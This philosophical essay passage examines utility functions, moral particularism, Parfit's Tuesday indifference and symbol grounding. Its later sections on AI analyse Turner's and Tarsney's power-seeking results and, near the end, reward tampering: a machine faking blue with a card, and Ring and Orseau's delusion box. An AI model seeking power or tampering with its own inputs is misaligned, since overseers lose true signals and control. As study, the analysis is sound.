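A list has no answer for a case that isn't on it, and this remains true however many entries we have seen. If someone chose each of the 1,048,576 numbers independently, then knowing a million of them would tell us nothing about the other 48,576. By contrast, if we know that utility is a sum of weights, we can ask about the world with none of the features and the 20 worlds with one feature each. Those 21 answers determine the other 1,048,555. If pairs interact as well, 211 answers are enough. (Philosophers have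 used a similar argument about how people learn to apply moral words to new cases.)

This argument assumes that we already know which terms to include. We can't learn this from the answers, because a sum of weights and countless functions with interactions all fit the same 21 numbers. But unlike a list, a sum of weights makes predictions that we can test, so we can ask about a few more worlds and find out whether it is wrong.

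Lists are also hard to check for errors. Suppose a clerk copies out the original eight utilities and drops a minus sign, so that world 6 becomes 4 instead of −4. We couldn't detect the mistake from the list alone, because any entry could be 4. But if we know that the utilities are sums of weights, we can calculate from the other seven worlds that world 6 should be −4, which makes the mistake easy to find. A sincere preference for world 6 could produce the same discrepancy, so we would have to ask the woman whether to correct the entry.

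These considerations favour a rule with a short list of exceptions over either extreme. The rule covers new cases, and the list preserves any exceptions that the agent confirms when we ask about them. With 20 features, specifying each exception takes 20 yes-or-no answers to identify the world and one number for its utility. However, we can't be sure we have found all the exceptions, and the rule will be wrong about any we have missed.

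### How much the complexity premise excludes

In his fourth step, Armstrong assumed that neither utility function is more complicated than the universe, which he took to rule out exhaustive lists. The premise is plausible, since no actual agent could store a function that complicated. One way to measure a function's complexity is by the length of the shortest program that calculates it.

By this measure, the step excludes nearly all lists. Suppose it takes N bits to specify one complete world, so that there are 2^N worlds, and each world gets a utility of 0 or 1. A list then has one bit per world, or 2^N bits in total. Fewer than 2^k programs are less than k bits long, so there are far fewer short programs than lists. Almost every list therefore needs a program about as long as the list itself, and 2^N bits is vastly more than the N bits needed to describe a world. This holds for any N, so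 we don't need to know how complicated the universe is.

But a rule with one exception passes this step, as we have seen, and so does a rule with a thousand. With 300 yes-or-no features, each exception takes 300 bits to identify the combination and perhaps 64 more to state its utility. A thousand exceptions would add 364,000 bits to the rule, or about 46 kilobytes, which is less than most photographs. The argument excludes only functions more complicated than the universe, so it does not exclude this one.

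The premise is more effective against an exception for one complete world than against an exception for a whole class of worlds. Picking out a typical world takes N bits, as many as describing it. The function that gives 1 to the exact history in which a man boiled his watch, and 0 to every other, is therefore about as complicated as the universe and lies at the limit of what Armstrong allows. Exceptions for whole classes of worlds take far fewer bits. "Days with pain, company and rain" is a short description, even though it applies to a huge number of complete worlds. People are also most likely to make exceptions of this kind.

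Some lists also look patternless but can be generated by a short program. Suppose we write the 20 yes-or-no answers about a world as a string of 1s and 0s, read it as a binary number n, and let the world's utility be the digit of π in the nth decimal place, starting from zero. A program a few lines long can calculate all 1,048,576 utilities, yet no weights or small set of interaction terms would predict how the utility changes when we change one feature. This function passes step 4 easily, although it is hard to see what concept it could be grounded in.

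### What "most" utility functions favour

Claims about what most utility functions have in common depend on whether we count arbitrary lists of utilities or only functions with a few feature weights. The best-known claims of this kind are about AI. Some researchers argue that an AI with almost any goal would try to gain power, because power helps with almost any goal. They call this instrumental convergence. To prove it, they have to define "almost any".

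In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) takes any assignment of numbers to outcomes and considers every rearrangement of those numbers. He says that most utility functions favour one option over another if, for any starting numbers, at least as many rearrangements favour the first option as the second. Suppose an agent can reach two outcomes by staying where it is and 98 by leaving. If all 100 outcomes have different utilities, the best one is among the 98 in 98% of the rearrangements, so most functions favour leaving, by 49 rearrangements to 1.

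Turner applies this to *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. He considers an agent that maximises the reward for the screen shown after 1,000 steps. If every possible screen can have any reward, leaving the first room is favoured by a very large margin, because far more screens are possible outside it.

He then considers rewards that depend only on the items the agent is carrying, with one weight for each of the four kinds of item. Most of these rewards still favour leaving, but he proves a margin of only 3 to 1. A figure like this might arise, for example, if the agent can keep just one item and only the key is in the first room. There are 24 ways to assign four different positive weights to the four items. The key gets the largest weight in 6 of them, and the agent leaves in the other 18. The number of screens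 no longer affects the result, because screens with the same items get the same reward.

In other cases, counting functions with weights can reverse the result. Suppose one door leads to two rooms, one completely dark and the other the brightest in the building. A second door leads to 98 rooms of intermediate brightness. If we count rearrangements of arbitrary utilities, 98% favour the second door. But if utility is brightness multiplied by a weight, every function with a nonzero weight favours the first door, because the brightest room has the highest utility when the weight is positive and the dark room has the highest when it is negative.

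Turner's thesis includes a condition that prevents this kind of reversal. His results carry over to functions that weight features if swapping outcomes in the way his proof requires has the same effect as swapping features. The building example has only one feature, so there is nothing to swap it with, and the condition fails.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses probabilities instead of counting. He supposes that an agent gets its utility function at random and makes three assumptions about the probabilities. Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of those utilities among the outcomes, no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and the agent is almost certain not to value all outcomes equally. He intends these assumptions to represent complete ignorance of the agent's goals.

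They do not represent ignorance about the weights in a feature-based function. If we rearrange the utilities of the 100 rooms, they will usually not rise or fall steadily with brightness, so the assumption about rearrangements fails. And if we choose each of 1,048,576 utilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, which Tarsney mentions as one way of getting precise predictions, the probability that a constant and 20 weights will fit them all exactly is zero.

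Tarsney does prove that a random agent is more likely to choose a path that keeps all the options of another path and adds new ones. But he also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations so that a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the more powerful one. His proof compares two paths. With ten outcomes, they work like this:

- Path A lets the agent rule out one outcome, and the other nine then have a probability of 1/9 each.
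- Path B lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, and the other nine then have a probability of 1/12 each.

Suppose an easily pleased agent gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the other nine a utility of 1. Path A is worth 1 to it, because it can rule out the bad outcome, and path B is worth only 11/12. If a hard-to-please agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0, path A is worth 1/9 to it and path B 1/4. Since any of the ten outcomes could be the exceptional one, neither kind of agent violates the assumption about rearrangements, and small variations on them can satisfy all three assumptions. So even for arbitrary lists, we can't predict which path a random agent will take unless we know something about how its utilities arise.

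Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. Turner notes that people usually specify rewards compactly, using noticeable features of a situation, and that machines can learn to maximise such rewards more easily. If so, results about arbitrary lists may be a poor guide to the systems people build. We would also need to know which features the designers use and which combinations of them each option makes available.

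## Exceptions and patterns in ethics

A rule with a few stipulated exceptions takes little storage, satisfies the axioms of rational choice and stays within Armstrong's limit on complexity, but that doesn't settle whether we should accept the exceptions. If pain makes most days worse, it seems fair to ask why it should improve a wet day with friends. Moral philosophers have long had a similar debate about whether right acts follow a pattern and whether a moral view can include exceptions that nothing explains.

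### Supervenience and universalisability

Almost everyone in this debate accepts supervenience, the principle that two cases can't differ in value unless they differ in some other respect. The philosopher R. M. Hare, who first used the term this way in print in 1952, thought the principle held for ordinary evaluations as well as moral ones. If one room is nice and another isn't, they must also differ in some other way, perhaps in the furniture or the colour of the walls.

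Hare also held that moral judgements are universalisable. Someone who judges an act right must judge every exactly similar act right, whoever performs it and whoever suffers from it. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he imagined that A owes money to B, who owes money to C, and that the law lets creditors send debtors to prison. B wants to have A locked up. But if B judges that he ought to do this, he must also judge that C ought to have B locked up. Most people in B's position would withdraw the judgement. B can keep it if he is willing to go to prison, and Hare admitted that universalisability alone could not refute a fanatic who stuck to his ideals however much he would suffer for them.

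Supervenience and universalisability both permit a moral code that simply lists a verdict for every kind of act. Suppose three yes-or-no features describe an act completely: whether it breaks a promise, whether it saves a life and whether it gives pleasure. There are then eight kinds of act, and each can be right or wrong, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible moral codes. All 256 satisfy both principles, provided that acts of the same kind always get the same verdict. We can reproduce only 104 of them by giving each feature a weight and calling an act right when the total is high enough. With four features, the figure is 1,882 codes out of 65,536, and with five it is 94,572 out of about 4.3 billion.

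In practice, the principles restrict us even less than this suggests, because no two real acts are exactly alike. Supervenience requires only some difference between a right act and a wrong one, and that difference could be whether a distant star ever shone. To exclude differences like this, we would have to add something like Broome's condition that the difference justify a preference.

Jackson's endless string of descriptions of right acts also came from supervenience, but such a string is not what people usually mean by a moral principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports that both sides in the debate agree on this. The string would include irrelevant details and wouldn't explain why any of the acts were right.

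### Learning the word "right"

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith give a separate argument that right acts have more in common than being on the same list. They begin with someone who hears that an act broke a promise and concludes that it was wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise was the only way to save a life, and decides the act was right. Later she learns that many more people died as a result, and returns to her first view. Her judgement changes with the description of the act, and the question is whether it changes in any regular way.

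Moral particularists deny that right and wrong follow from general principles. Some also think that right acts have nothing in common that we could state in descriptive terms, which means without using words like "right" or "good". The argument against them goes like this:

1. People learn the word "right" from a finite number of examples.
2. They can then apply it to new acts, and they often agree with each other about them.
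3. If the descriptive conditions that make acts right formed a list with no pattern, the examples would give no guidance about new acts.
4. So the conditions form a pattern.

The third step is plausible because a patternless moral code, like a patternless list of utilities, can't be extended to new cases. A child who had memorised a million of the code's verdicts would still have to guess the next one.

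The pattern doesn't have to be simple, and people don't have to be able to state it. An English speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing which rule it breaks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this comparison to answer particularists who say that a wise person just sees what to do. Even if she does, she may still be responding to a pattern.

But the argument establishes only as much regularity as we need to explain people's success, and people are much better at judging familiar acts than strange ones. Suppose the true moral code followed a rule in all but 1,000 of the 1,048,576 combinations of 20 features. Someone who had learned the rule but not the exceptions would still judge more than 99.9% of the combinations correctly. If the exceptions were also rare in everyday life, she might never notice a mistake. So our ability to learn "right" is good evidence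 against an exhaustive list, but hardly any evidence against a few special cases.

The argument is also about "right", a word that many people share. An individual's utilities don't have to be teachable, so a person could have a patternless utility function even if "right" had a pattern. She just couldn't work out her utility for a case she hadn't yet given a number.

### Whether an outsider could see the pattern

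John McDowell, whose work in the 1970s and 1980s inspired many particularists, would reject the third step. He thought people learn moral concepts by coming to share a way of looking at things, which lets them see what a new case has in common with the old ones. Someone without that outlook might find nothing in common between the cases and be unable to continue the series.

Humour is a helpful comparison. A pun, a fall and a badly timed silence can all be funny. Someone without a sense of humour could study a thousand examples and still not know what would be funny next, but the rest of us can easily tell. For McDowell, the examples would still guide a learner because they have something in common, even though we can't describe it without using the concept of being funny.

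This reply could support either of two claims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls weak and strong "shapelessness". The weak claim is that the meaning of a word like "right" doesn't include a descriptive pattern. The strong claim is that right acts share no descriptive pattern. McDowell's example of the outsider supports only the weak claim, because someone who already knew which acts were right might examine them and discover a pattern, much as a linguist discovers rules of grammar that native speakers have never put into words. We can't learn whether they would find one just by thinking about the meaning of "right".

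Anyone's judgements must also have some pattern, because no brain could store a separate verdict for every combination of 300 yes-or-no features. If a person can judge any combination we describe to her, something much smaller than the full list must be producing her verdicts. This applies to McDowell's sensitive insider as much as to anyone who consciously follows rules. McDowell could reply that even well-trained people make mistakes. An act is right because it deserves approval, and the acts that deserve approval might be less regular than the acts that receive it. But then nobody could reliably detect the irregular part of morality.

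*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) discusses another argument from Jackson, Pettit and Smith. They consider it obvious that words apply to things because of how those things are, and think this can't be true of "right" if right acts have no descriptive similarity. A particularist could answer that each right act is right because of how it is, but deny that the same thing makes them all right. One act might be right because it keeps a promise and another because it breaks one. We would then need to ask why we use the same word for both, which brings us back to the argument about learning.

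### Features that count both ways

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, based his case on holism about reasons, the view that a feature can count in favour of one act and against another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a funny remark. The humour is usually a reason to make the remark, but may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive. It may be a reason only if the audience is receptive, and a stronger one if everybody is too gloomy. In other cases, it could be a reason to keep quiet.

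Holism is compatible with a short rule. Suppose being funny adds 2 to the value of an inoffensive remark but subtracts 1 from the value of an offensive one, because people repeat it. If being offensive costs 4, the value of a remark is

V = 2f − 4o − 3fo

where f is 1 if it is funny, o is 1 if it is offensive, and each is 0 otherwise. Humour counts both for and against making a remark, yet three numbers cover every case. Jackson, Pettit and Smith were prepared to accept holism for this sort of reason. Their argument is aimed at the view that no finite set of principles could tell us how features combine.

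Dancy replied that if holism is true, any principles that happened to fit would be "cosmic accidents". Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend principles, disagree. They argue that if being good just is being a pleasure that involves no malice, then pleasure counts in favour of some acts and not others, and the principle that determines which is no accident.

Other philosophers have tried to avoid holism by including more of the circumstances in each reason. On their view, the whole reason to make a remark might be that it is funny, inoffensive and likely to amuse this audience. A reason of this kind always counts the same way. But if we include enough of the circumstances, the same reason will seldom occur twice. We met a similar difficulty when we allowed features so specific that each applied to only one world.

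Selim Berker (2007) argues that particularists can't explain what a reason is. They often say that a reason "counts in favour" of an act, but they deny that any finite rule determines how reasons combine into a verdict. Without such a rule, Berker thinks, "counting in favour" is an empty metaphor. In the altered list, for example, World 6 has a utility of 3 and contains pain, company and rain. From the list alone, we can compare this utility with the others, but we can't tell how much of the 3 is due to the company and how much to the rain.

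Dancy's particularism doesn't support stipulating exceptions. He thinks that some features have a default status. Pain is bad by default, so we don't need a further explanation when it is bad, but when it isn't bad, something must explain why. He thinks we can't list all the possible explanations in advance, but each exception still needs one. More generally, particularists and generalists agree that if an act is wrong, some other feature of it must make it wrong. A particularist therefore has as much cause as anyone else to object if someone raises the utility of world 6 for no reason.

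### Principles with built-in exceptions

Several philosophers have looked for principles that allow exceptions without listing them all. Richard Holton (2002) proposed that moral principles contain a hidden clause, "and that's it". On this view, "lying is wrong" means that an act is wrong if it is a lie, and that's it. The clause holds when no other principle overrides the principle against lying, given the facts of the case.

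In the promise example, we would need three principles:

- If an act breaks a promise, and that's it, it is wrong.
- If it breaks a promise to save a life, and that's it, it is right.
- If it breaks a promise to save a life but costs many more lives, and that's it, it is wrong.

None of these principles has an exception, because each gives way when a later one applies. Holton doesn't think the series has to end. He believes that each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but that no finite set of principles explains them all.

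Mark Lance and Margaret Little defend a looser version, in which principles hold only in normal conditions. Lying is wrong in normal conditions, but people playing a game of bluff may deceive each other. Deception is part of the fun there, so the ban on lying has no point, and no other principle is needed to override it.

McKeever and Ridge go further towards traditional principles. They begin with default principles, such as that the pleasure an act would give is a reason to do it unless some other feature of the situation explains why it isn't. They then argue that only a finite number of features can be reasons, and only a finite number of others can cancel or change them. If there were 20 such features, each with a weight and three of the others that could cancel it, a learner would have to master 80 facts instead of a separate verdict for each of the 1,048,576 possible combinations.

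McKeever and Ridge argue for this from practical wisdom, the ability to judge reliably in a wide range of new situations. They think a wise person has absorbed a "finite and manageable set" of principles that "together codify all of morality". *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014), which quotes these phrases, disputes this. It argues that we should separate how someone knows that a particular act is right from the other things a theory of moral knowledge has to explain, and that particularists may then be able to explain such knowledge quite easily. Other critics think McKeever and Ridge expect too much of wisdom, since even wise people can fail in situations unlike any they have known.

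All these accounts leave room for exceptions that nobody has thought of yet. But each exception must result from a further principle, abnormal conditions or a feature that cancels a reason, and an exception that someone simply stipulates does not.

### Pain on future Tuesdays

The most famous stipulated exception is in *Reasons and Persons*, where Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a man who cares about the quality of all his future experiences except those on Tuesdays. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday, even though he knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will be the one who suffers. He also knows that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

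The man prefers agony to mild pain only because the agony will be on a Tuesday. Parfit writes, "This is no reason," and thinks that preferring the worse of two pains for no reason is a clear case of irrationality.

Parfit offers examples closer to ordinary life for those who find indifference to Tuesdays too bizarre to discuss. Many people care less about pain the further in the future it is. Parfit imagines a man who cares equally about everything in the next year and half as much about everything after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months' time over two weeks of pain in 11 months' time, because he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. Another man gives generously to people who live within a mile of his home and ignores those a quarter of a mile further out. In each case, Parfit objects that the concern depends on a purely positional property and draws an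 arbitrary line. In an interview, Parfit (1995) called indifference to Tuesdays "more obviously arbitrary" than the ordinary bias towards the near future.

Parfit doesn't think every preference needs a reason. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and many can't bear the squeak of chalk although they don't mind very similar sounds. He thinks none of these people are irrational. He also defends whims, such as the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of wanting there to be parsley on the moon because one likes the idea. So Parfit lets people stipulate a good deal, but he objects to arbitrary distinctions between equally bad pains or equally good pleasures.

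The woman now prefers world 6 to world 2, which differs only in being painless. Parfit allows that someone might reasonably choose the greater pain as a penance, to toughen herself, or because she expected to become wiser. If the woman has no such reason, he would have to call her preference irrational. World 6 isn't one of his clearest cases, though, because it doesn't involve a date or a distance.

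### Whether the exception is incoherent

"Irrational" can mean that a preference conflicts with the agent's other preferences, and the preferences of Parfit's man conflict over time. Suppose his operation is due on Wednesday. On Monday he pays £5 to move it to Tuesday, although it will hurt much more then. Just after midnight he starts to care about Tuesday's pain and pays £50 to move the operation back to Wednesday. He has spent £55 and has the same operation he started with.

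The conflict disappears if he is also indifferent to Tuesday's pain on Tuesday itself. His utility might then be minus his total pain on all other days. This function satisfies the axioms of rational choice, and it depends on features, since we can specify both pain and the day of the week without mentioning his utilities. It also satisfies supervenience, because pains on different days differ in when they happen. If Hare objected that "Tuesday" belongs to one particular calendar, the man could instead ignore pain on every seventh day of his life and agree that others may do the same.

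Sharon Street defended the coherence of such a man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She thinks what an agent has reason to do depends on the agent's own values. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains that she distinguishes the two versions of the case. In the first, it is almost as if another person took over the man's body once a week. On other days he arranges for his Tuesday self to suffer, and on Tuesdays he tries to undo the arrangement.

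In the second version, a man called Indy is indifferent to Tuesday's pain at all times. Street asks us to imagine his life in detail. On Tuesdays he becomes detached from his pain, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, and he may not suffer from it in the usual way. She argues that he seems less irrational once we picture this clearly.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that Indy isn't really making an exception for Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. His preferences may therefore be tracking a difference in how the pain feels. To remove that difference, we can offer him a choice:

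- On Tuesday, a machine gives him the full experience of intense suffering, after making him believe that it is Wednesday.
- On Wednesday, the machine gives him moderate suffering.

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

The objection works well against the picture of the calm monk. We sympathised with Indy because a feature of his experience explained the exception, and without that feature we no longer sympathise. But the objection doesn't show that a man who chose the machine on Tuesday would be incoherent. It relies only on the intuition that he would be irrational. Street could accept that the man seems very strange and still say that his preferences are coherent.

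### Whether a bare want makes sense

Elizabeth Anscombe raised a different worry in *Intention* (1957). She imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud but doesn't want it for anything. We would naturally try to find out what he sees in it. Perhaps it is a symbol of something, or he enjoys the feel of it. If he insists that nothing about the mud is desirable and that he just wants it, Anscombe thinks we can't understand what he is telling us.

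She requires only that the man describe the mud in a way that shows what attracts him. The want needn't be wise or good. If he says it smells of the river where he grew up, we understand him, even if we wouldn't want the mud ourselves. Nagel's reason for putting parsley on the moon, that one might like the idea, is a very thin description of this sort. If that is enough, the man with the mud can easily make himself understood.

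Parfit's man is easy to understand in this sense. He chooses the operation on Tuesday to avoid pain on Wednesday, and everyone can see what is desirable about avoiding pain. His indifference to Tuesday's pain puzzles us, but Anscombe's question is about wants, and people don't usually have to find anything attractive in a thing to be indifferent to it. So her argument gives us no grounds for calling him unintelligible, however odd he is.

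It has more force against the entry for world 6, since the woman prefers a day with pain to the same day without it. If she says that her friends are kindest when she is ill and the weather is miserable, we can understand her preference. But she has then cited a further feature, their kindness, so the entry no longer looks like a bare stipulation.

### Whether a bare want gives a reason

In *Putting Rationality in its Place* (1993), Warren Quinn describes a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He has no further purpose, such as hearing music or news. Quinn argues that this disposition gives him no reason to turn on a radio, not even a weak one.

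We can write a utility function for this man by counting the radios that are on. The function would be coherent, depend on a feature of the world and predict what he does. If Quinn is right, none of this gives the man a reason to turn radios on. A decision theorist could agree, since the axioms only constrain how the man pursues the ends he has.

Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, distinguishes desire-based theories, on which our desires or aims provide all our reasons for acting, from value-based theories, on which reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving. He accepts a value-based theory but says desire-based theories are more popular, especially in economics. The two usually give the same answer about whether someone has a reason, because people mostly want things worth having. They differ on whether there are reasons to have a desire in the first place.

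Those who hold desire-based theories usually trace them to Hume. One possible reply they can make to Quinn is that his man doesn't have a real desire. People who want something normally find the thought of it attractive, keep thinking about it and are disappointed if they don't get it. If we add all this to the example, the man does seem to have some reason to reach for the switch. Parfit would reply that this reason comes from the pleasure of succeeding or the distress of failing, so the desire itself still provides no reason.

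A bolder answer is that the man does have a reason, but one so weak and peculiar that we would never normally mention it. This answer is consistent, but most people who hear the example find it hard to believe.

Hume argued that justification has to stop somewhere. A man exercises to stay healthy, and wants to be healthy because illness is painful. He can't give a reason for hating pain, and we don't think he needs one. A Humean can ask why radios should be different. Parfit agrees that liking or disliking a sensation needs no justification, but he thinks that preferring agony on a Tuesday does, because the badness of agony is itself a reason to avoid it, whatever the day.

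Some desire-based theories do allow us to criticise a preference. On what Parfit calls the deliberative version, a person has a reason to do something only if she would be motivated to do it after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. The woman who prefers world 6 might lose that preference once she remembered what her last wet, painful day was like. If she kept it, we would have no further grounds for criticising it on this kind of theory. Parfit thinks she could know every relevant fact, deliberate perfectly and still have no reason for her preference.

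## How a utility function can track something in the world

Quinn's man wants radios to be on, and whether or not this gives him a reason to act, he can tell when a radio is on. A machine may lack even that ability. Something has to connect the r in its formula −5p + 2c − r with rain, and make its utility depend on rain itself rather than the reading on a rain gauge. That connection has to hold whatever the machine later learns about rain.

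### Symbols and their meanings

Harnad compared the symbol grounding problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, and he gave two versions of the comparison. In the first, the learner already speaks another language and might, with great effort, succeed, much as scholars decipher ancient scripts. In the second, the learner has no first language and would go from one meaningless symbol to the next forever.

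Harnad grounds words in the senses. The brain keeps copies of the shapes a horse casts on the retina and uses them to judge whether two views are alike. It then learns to detect the features that distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and "horse" becomes the name for whatever sets off this detector. People can learn other words from descriptions, so someone with words for horses and stripes can learn "zebra" without seeing one.

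Taddeo and Floridi's *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* requires that any solution let the machine have sensors, memory and learning methods, but no meanings installed beforehand or supplied from outside. The paper reviews eight proposals from fifteen years of research and concludes that none meets this condition. Harnad's fails because someone has to help the machine find the right features. A trainer who corrects its answers supplies the categories. If the machine instead sorts images without correction, its designers have still built in a tendency to notice some features, and somebody has to check that the resulting groups make sense.

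The dispute has continued with language models, which learn mostly from text. *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI* (2025) repeats the complaint that the models' symbols refer only to one another, but also cites an argument that the models don't need grounding. In *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad accepts that we can learn new words from words we already understand, but insists that we can't learn all of them this way.

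An engineer can be less strict. If she wants a machine to keep a greenhouse dry, she won't mind having defined rain for it. She needs to know whether its variable r goes up and down with the rain, and whether it still will when conditions change.

### Armstrong's test

In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (2018), Armstrong defines a variable X inside an agent as a symbol for a feature x, in a set of environments E, if knowing X lets us predict x well in those environments. The definition includes E because people usually show that an agent doesn't understand something by finding a situation where it goes wrong.

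His main example is a thermostat. The philosopher John Searle had denied that thermostats have beliefs about temperature, and Armstrong thinks the real trouble is that a thermostat's internal variable predicts temperature badly outside a narrow range of conditions. He compares it with a person who has good instruments and badly wants the right answer, and with an imaginary superintelligent robot that wants the same:

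| Environments | Thermostat | Careful person | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | tracks temperature | tracks it | tracks it |
| Ordinary places | sometimes fails | tracks it | tracks it |
| A clumsy saboteur | fails | usually tracks it | tracks it |
| A very clever saboteur | fails | fails | tracks it |
| Every possible environment | fails | fails | sometimes fails |

In the laboratory, the thermostat's variable predicts both the temperature and the current in the wire from its thermometer, so it counts as a symbol for either. In an ordinary house, someone may leave the thermometer in the sun or connect the wire to something else. The variable then no longer matches the temperature but still matches the current, so Armstrong concludes that "measuring current is a much better description" of what the thermostat does. Unlike the thermostat, a person measuring the temperature would correct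 the error, for example by moving the thermometer into the shade.

The person's plain feeling of being hot tracks temperature poorly in almost every setting, because a fever, a chill or anger can change it. So the same person can have one variable that tracks temperature well and another that tracks it poorly, and we have to specify which one we are testing.

Armstrong later preferred the example of a greenhouse that someone might break into. In *Syntax vs semantics*, an alarm on the door is easy to fool, because a burglar can climb through a window. A heat-sensitive camera is harder to fool, and an attentive guard is harder still. This order doesn't always hold, because a burglar who sprays the camera's lens and then walks in through the door will set off the alarm but not the camera. Armstrong accepts that no agent that runs on a computer can be right in every environment, so he thinks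 symbols can be grounded to different degrees but never perfectly.

### Measuring how well a variable tracks a feature

Armstrong suggests measuring the connection by mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing X reduces our uncertainty about x. Suppose that a room is equally likely to be hot or cold. Before we look at the thermostat, our uncertainty is 1 bit, the amount that one fair coin toss resolves. If the thermostat's variable is right with probability q, whether the room is hot or cold, the uncertainty that remains after we look is

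H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

and the information is 1 − H(q). When q is 0.75, the remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.81 bits, so the variable carries only about 0.19 bits.

| How often the variable is right | Information about temperature |
|---|---|
| Always | 1 bit |
| 90% of the time | 0.53 bits |
| 75% of the time | 0.19 bits |
| 50% of the time | 0 bits |
| Never | 1 bit |

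A variable that is always wrong carries as much information as one that is always right, because we can reverse it. This fits Armstrong's earlier requirement that any method of grounding U should also ground −U.

The kind of error matters, not just the number. Suppose the sun makes the thermostat read "hot" in half of all cold rooms, but it never reads "cold" in a hot one. It is again right 75% of the time, but now carries 0.31 bits about the temperature, because a reading of "cold" is always correct. The wire signals "hot" three quarters of the time, so the variable carries all 0.81 bits of information about the current. By this measure, the thermostat tracks the current perfectly but the temperature rather badly.

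Counting correct answers can also mislead us. In a desert where it is hot 99% of the time, a thermostat stuck on "hot" is right 99% of the time but carries no information about the temperature.

### Objections to the test

The test assumes we already know which variable inside the agent to look at and which feature outside to compare it with. One reader of Armstrong's essay complained that he had assumed an ontology, a list of the kinds of things there are, without justifying it. Another pointed out that people understand cups by using them, long before they have a word for them, so an account that starts with variables may skip the hard part. Taddeo and Floridi could add that the concept of temperature comes from the person running the test. The test shows that we can use the thermostat's variable as evidence, but it doesn't answer Harnad's question of what the variable means to the thermostat.

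Armstrong has a partial answer. Suppose a meteorologist keeps getting the temperature right even when someone puts her thermometer in a fridge, leaves it in the sun or breaks its display. She can do this only if she knows how temperature affects other things, and that is a large part of what we mean by understanding it. But she can understand temperature and still get it wrong, for example by guessing carelessly on her day off. So we should ask how well she would do if she tried.

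If we can choose any feature we like, every variable tracks something. Suppose there is a waterfall near the greenhouse. We could list all the states of the water at moments when the guard believes there is an intruder, and define a feature as "the water being in one of the listed states". The guard's belief predicts this feature perfectly. This is the same trick that turned a series of coin tosses into a property of worlds. Armstrong's remedy is to penalise complicated definitions and require features that make sense without reference to the agent. This is reasonable, but it means we can't use the test to decide what counts as a feature. We need that standard beforehand, as we did for two exactly opposed agents.

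We can't choose the inner variable just by finding the one that best matches the feature of the world. A superintelligence with access to everything a person's senses register could probably estimate the temperature far better than the person can. Its estimate would track temperature very well, but it wouldn't be anything the person thinks or feels.

A finite set of environments also can't settle what a variable tracks. If we train a network to separate pictures of black cats from pictures of white dogs, its output could equally mean "cat" or "black", like the finger and the wire in the debate between two AIs. A picture of a white cat would distinguish these two meanings, but other possible meanings would remain. Suppose two features differ in only 1% of environments. If we pick environments at random, 10 tests have a 90% chance of missing the difference, and we need 459 tests to bring that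 chance below 1%. These figures apply only to random picks, and a saboteur will look for the environments where the features differ.

This matters more for utilities than for thermostats, because a utility function assigns a number to every possible world, including those where all the instruments fail. No test could confirm that an agent's estimate of rain is right in all of those worlds. But an agent can value rain without always being right about it. If someone fools the agent into thinking it is raining, the agent has made a mistake by its own standards.

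### Valuing blue and valuing a report of blue

An agent that values only its own readings can't make this kind of mistake. Recall the engineer who wants a machine to maximise the amount of blue in a room and finds it holding a blue card in front of its camera. Suppose the machine has three options:

| Option | Room that is blue | Camera image that is blue |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | 10% |
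| Paint the walls | 90% | 90% |
| Hold up the card | 10% | 100% |

A machine that values blue in the room will paint the walls, while one that values blue in the image will hold up the card. Both may know exactly what colour the walls are. The second machine's beliefs about the room could pass Armstrong's test in every environment we try, and it would still hold up the card, because those beliefs don't determine what it values. So we have to find out both what each of a machine's variables tracks and which of them its choices depend on.

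We can build the first kind of machine by having it predict what the world will be like under each option and apply its utility function to the prediction. It predicts that holding up the card will leave the room 10% blue, so it has no reason to hold up the card. It uses the camera only as evidence about the room. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed utility functions of this kind and called them model-based. As *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* points out, they need an accurate model of the world. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

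### Tampering with rewards

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), examined what happens when an agent can rewrite its own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that changes the agent's observations in any way the agent chooses. They then considered four idealised agents based on AIXI:

- An agent that maximises a reward signal uses the box to set the signal to its maximum.
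- An agent with a goal uses the box to produce the observations that count as reaching the goal.
- An agent that tries to predict its observations correctly uses the box to make them predictable.
- An agent that tries to learn as much as possible leaves the box alone most of the time, because the box can't tell it anything new about the world.

The reward-seeking agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will use the box once its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r). For r = 0.5, the threshold is 2/3.

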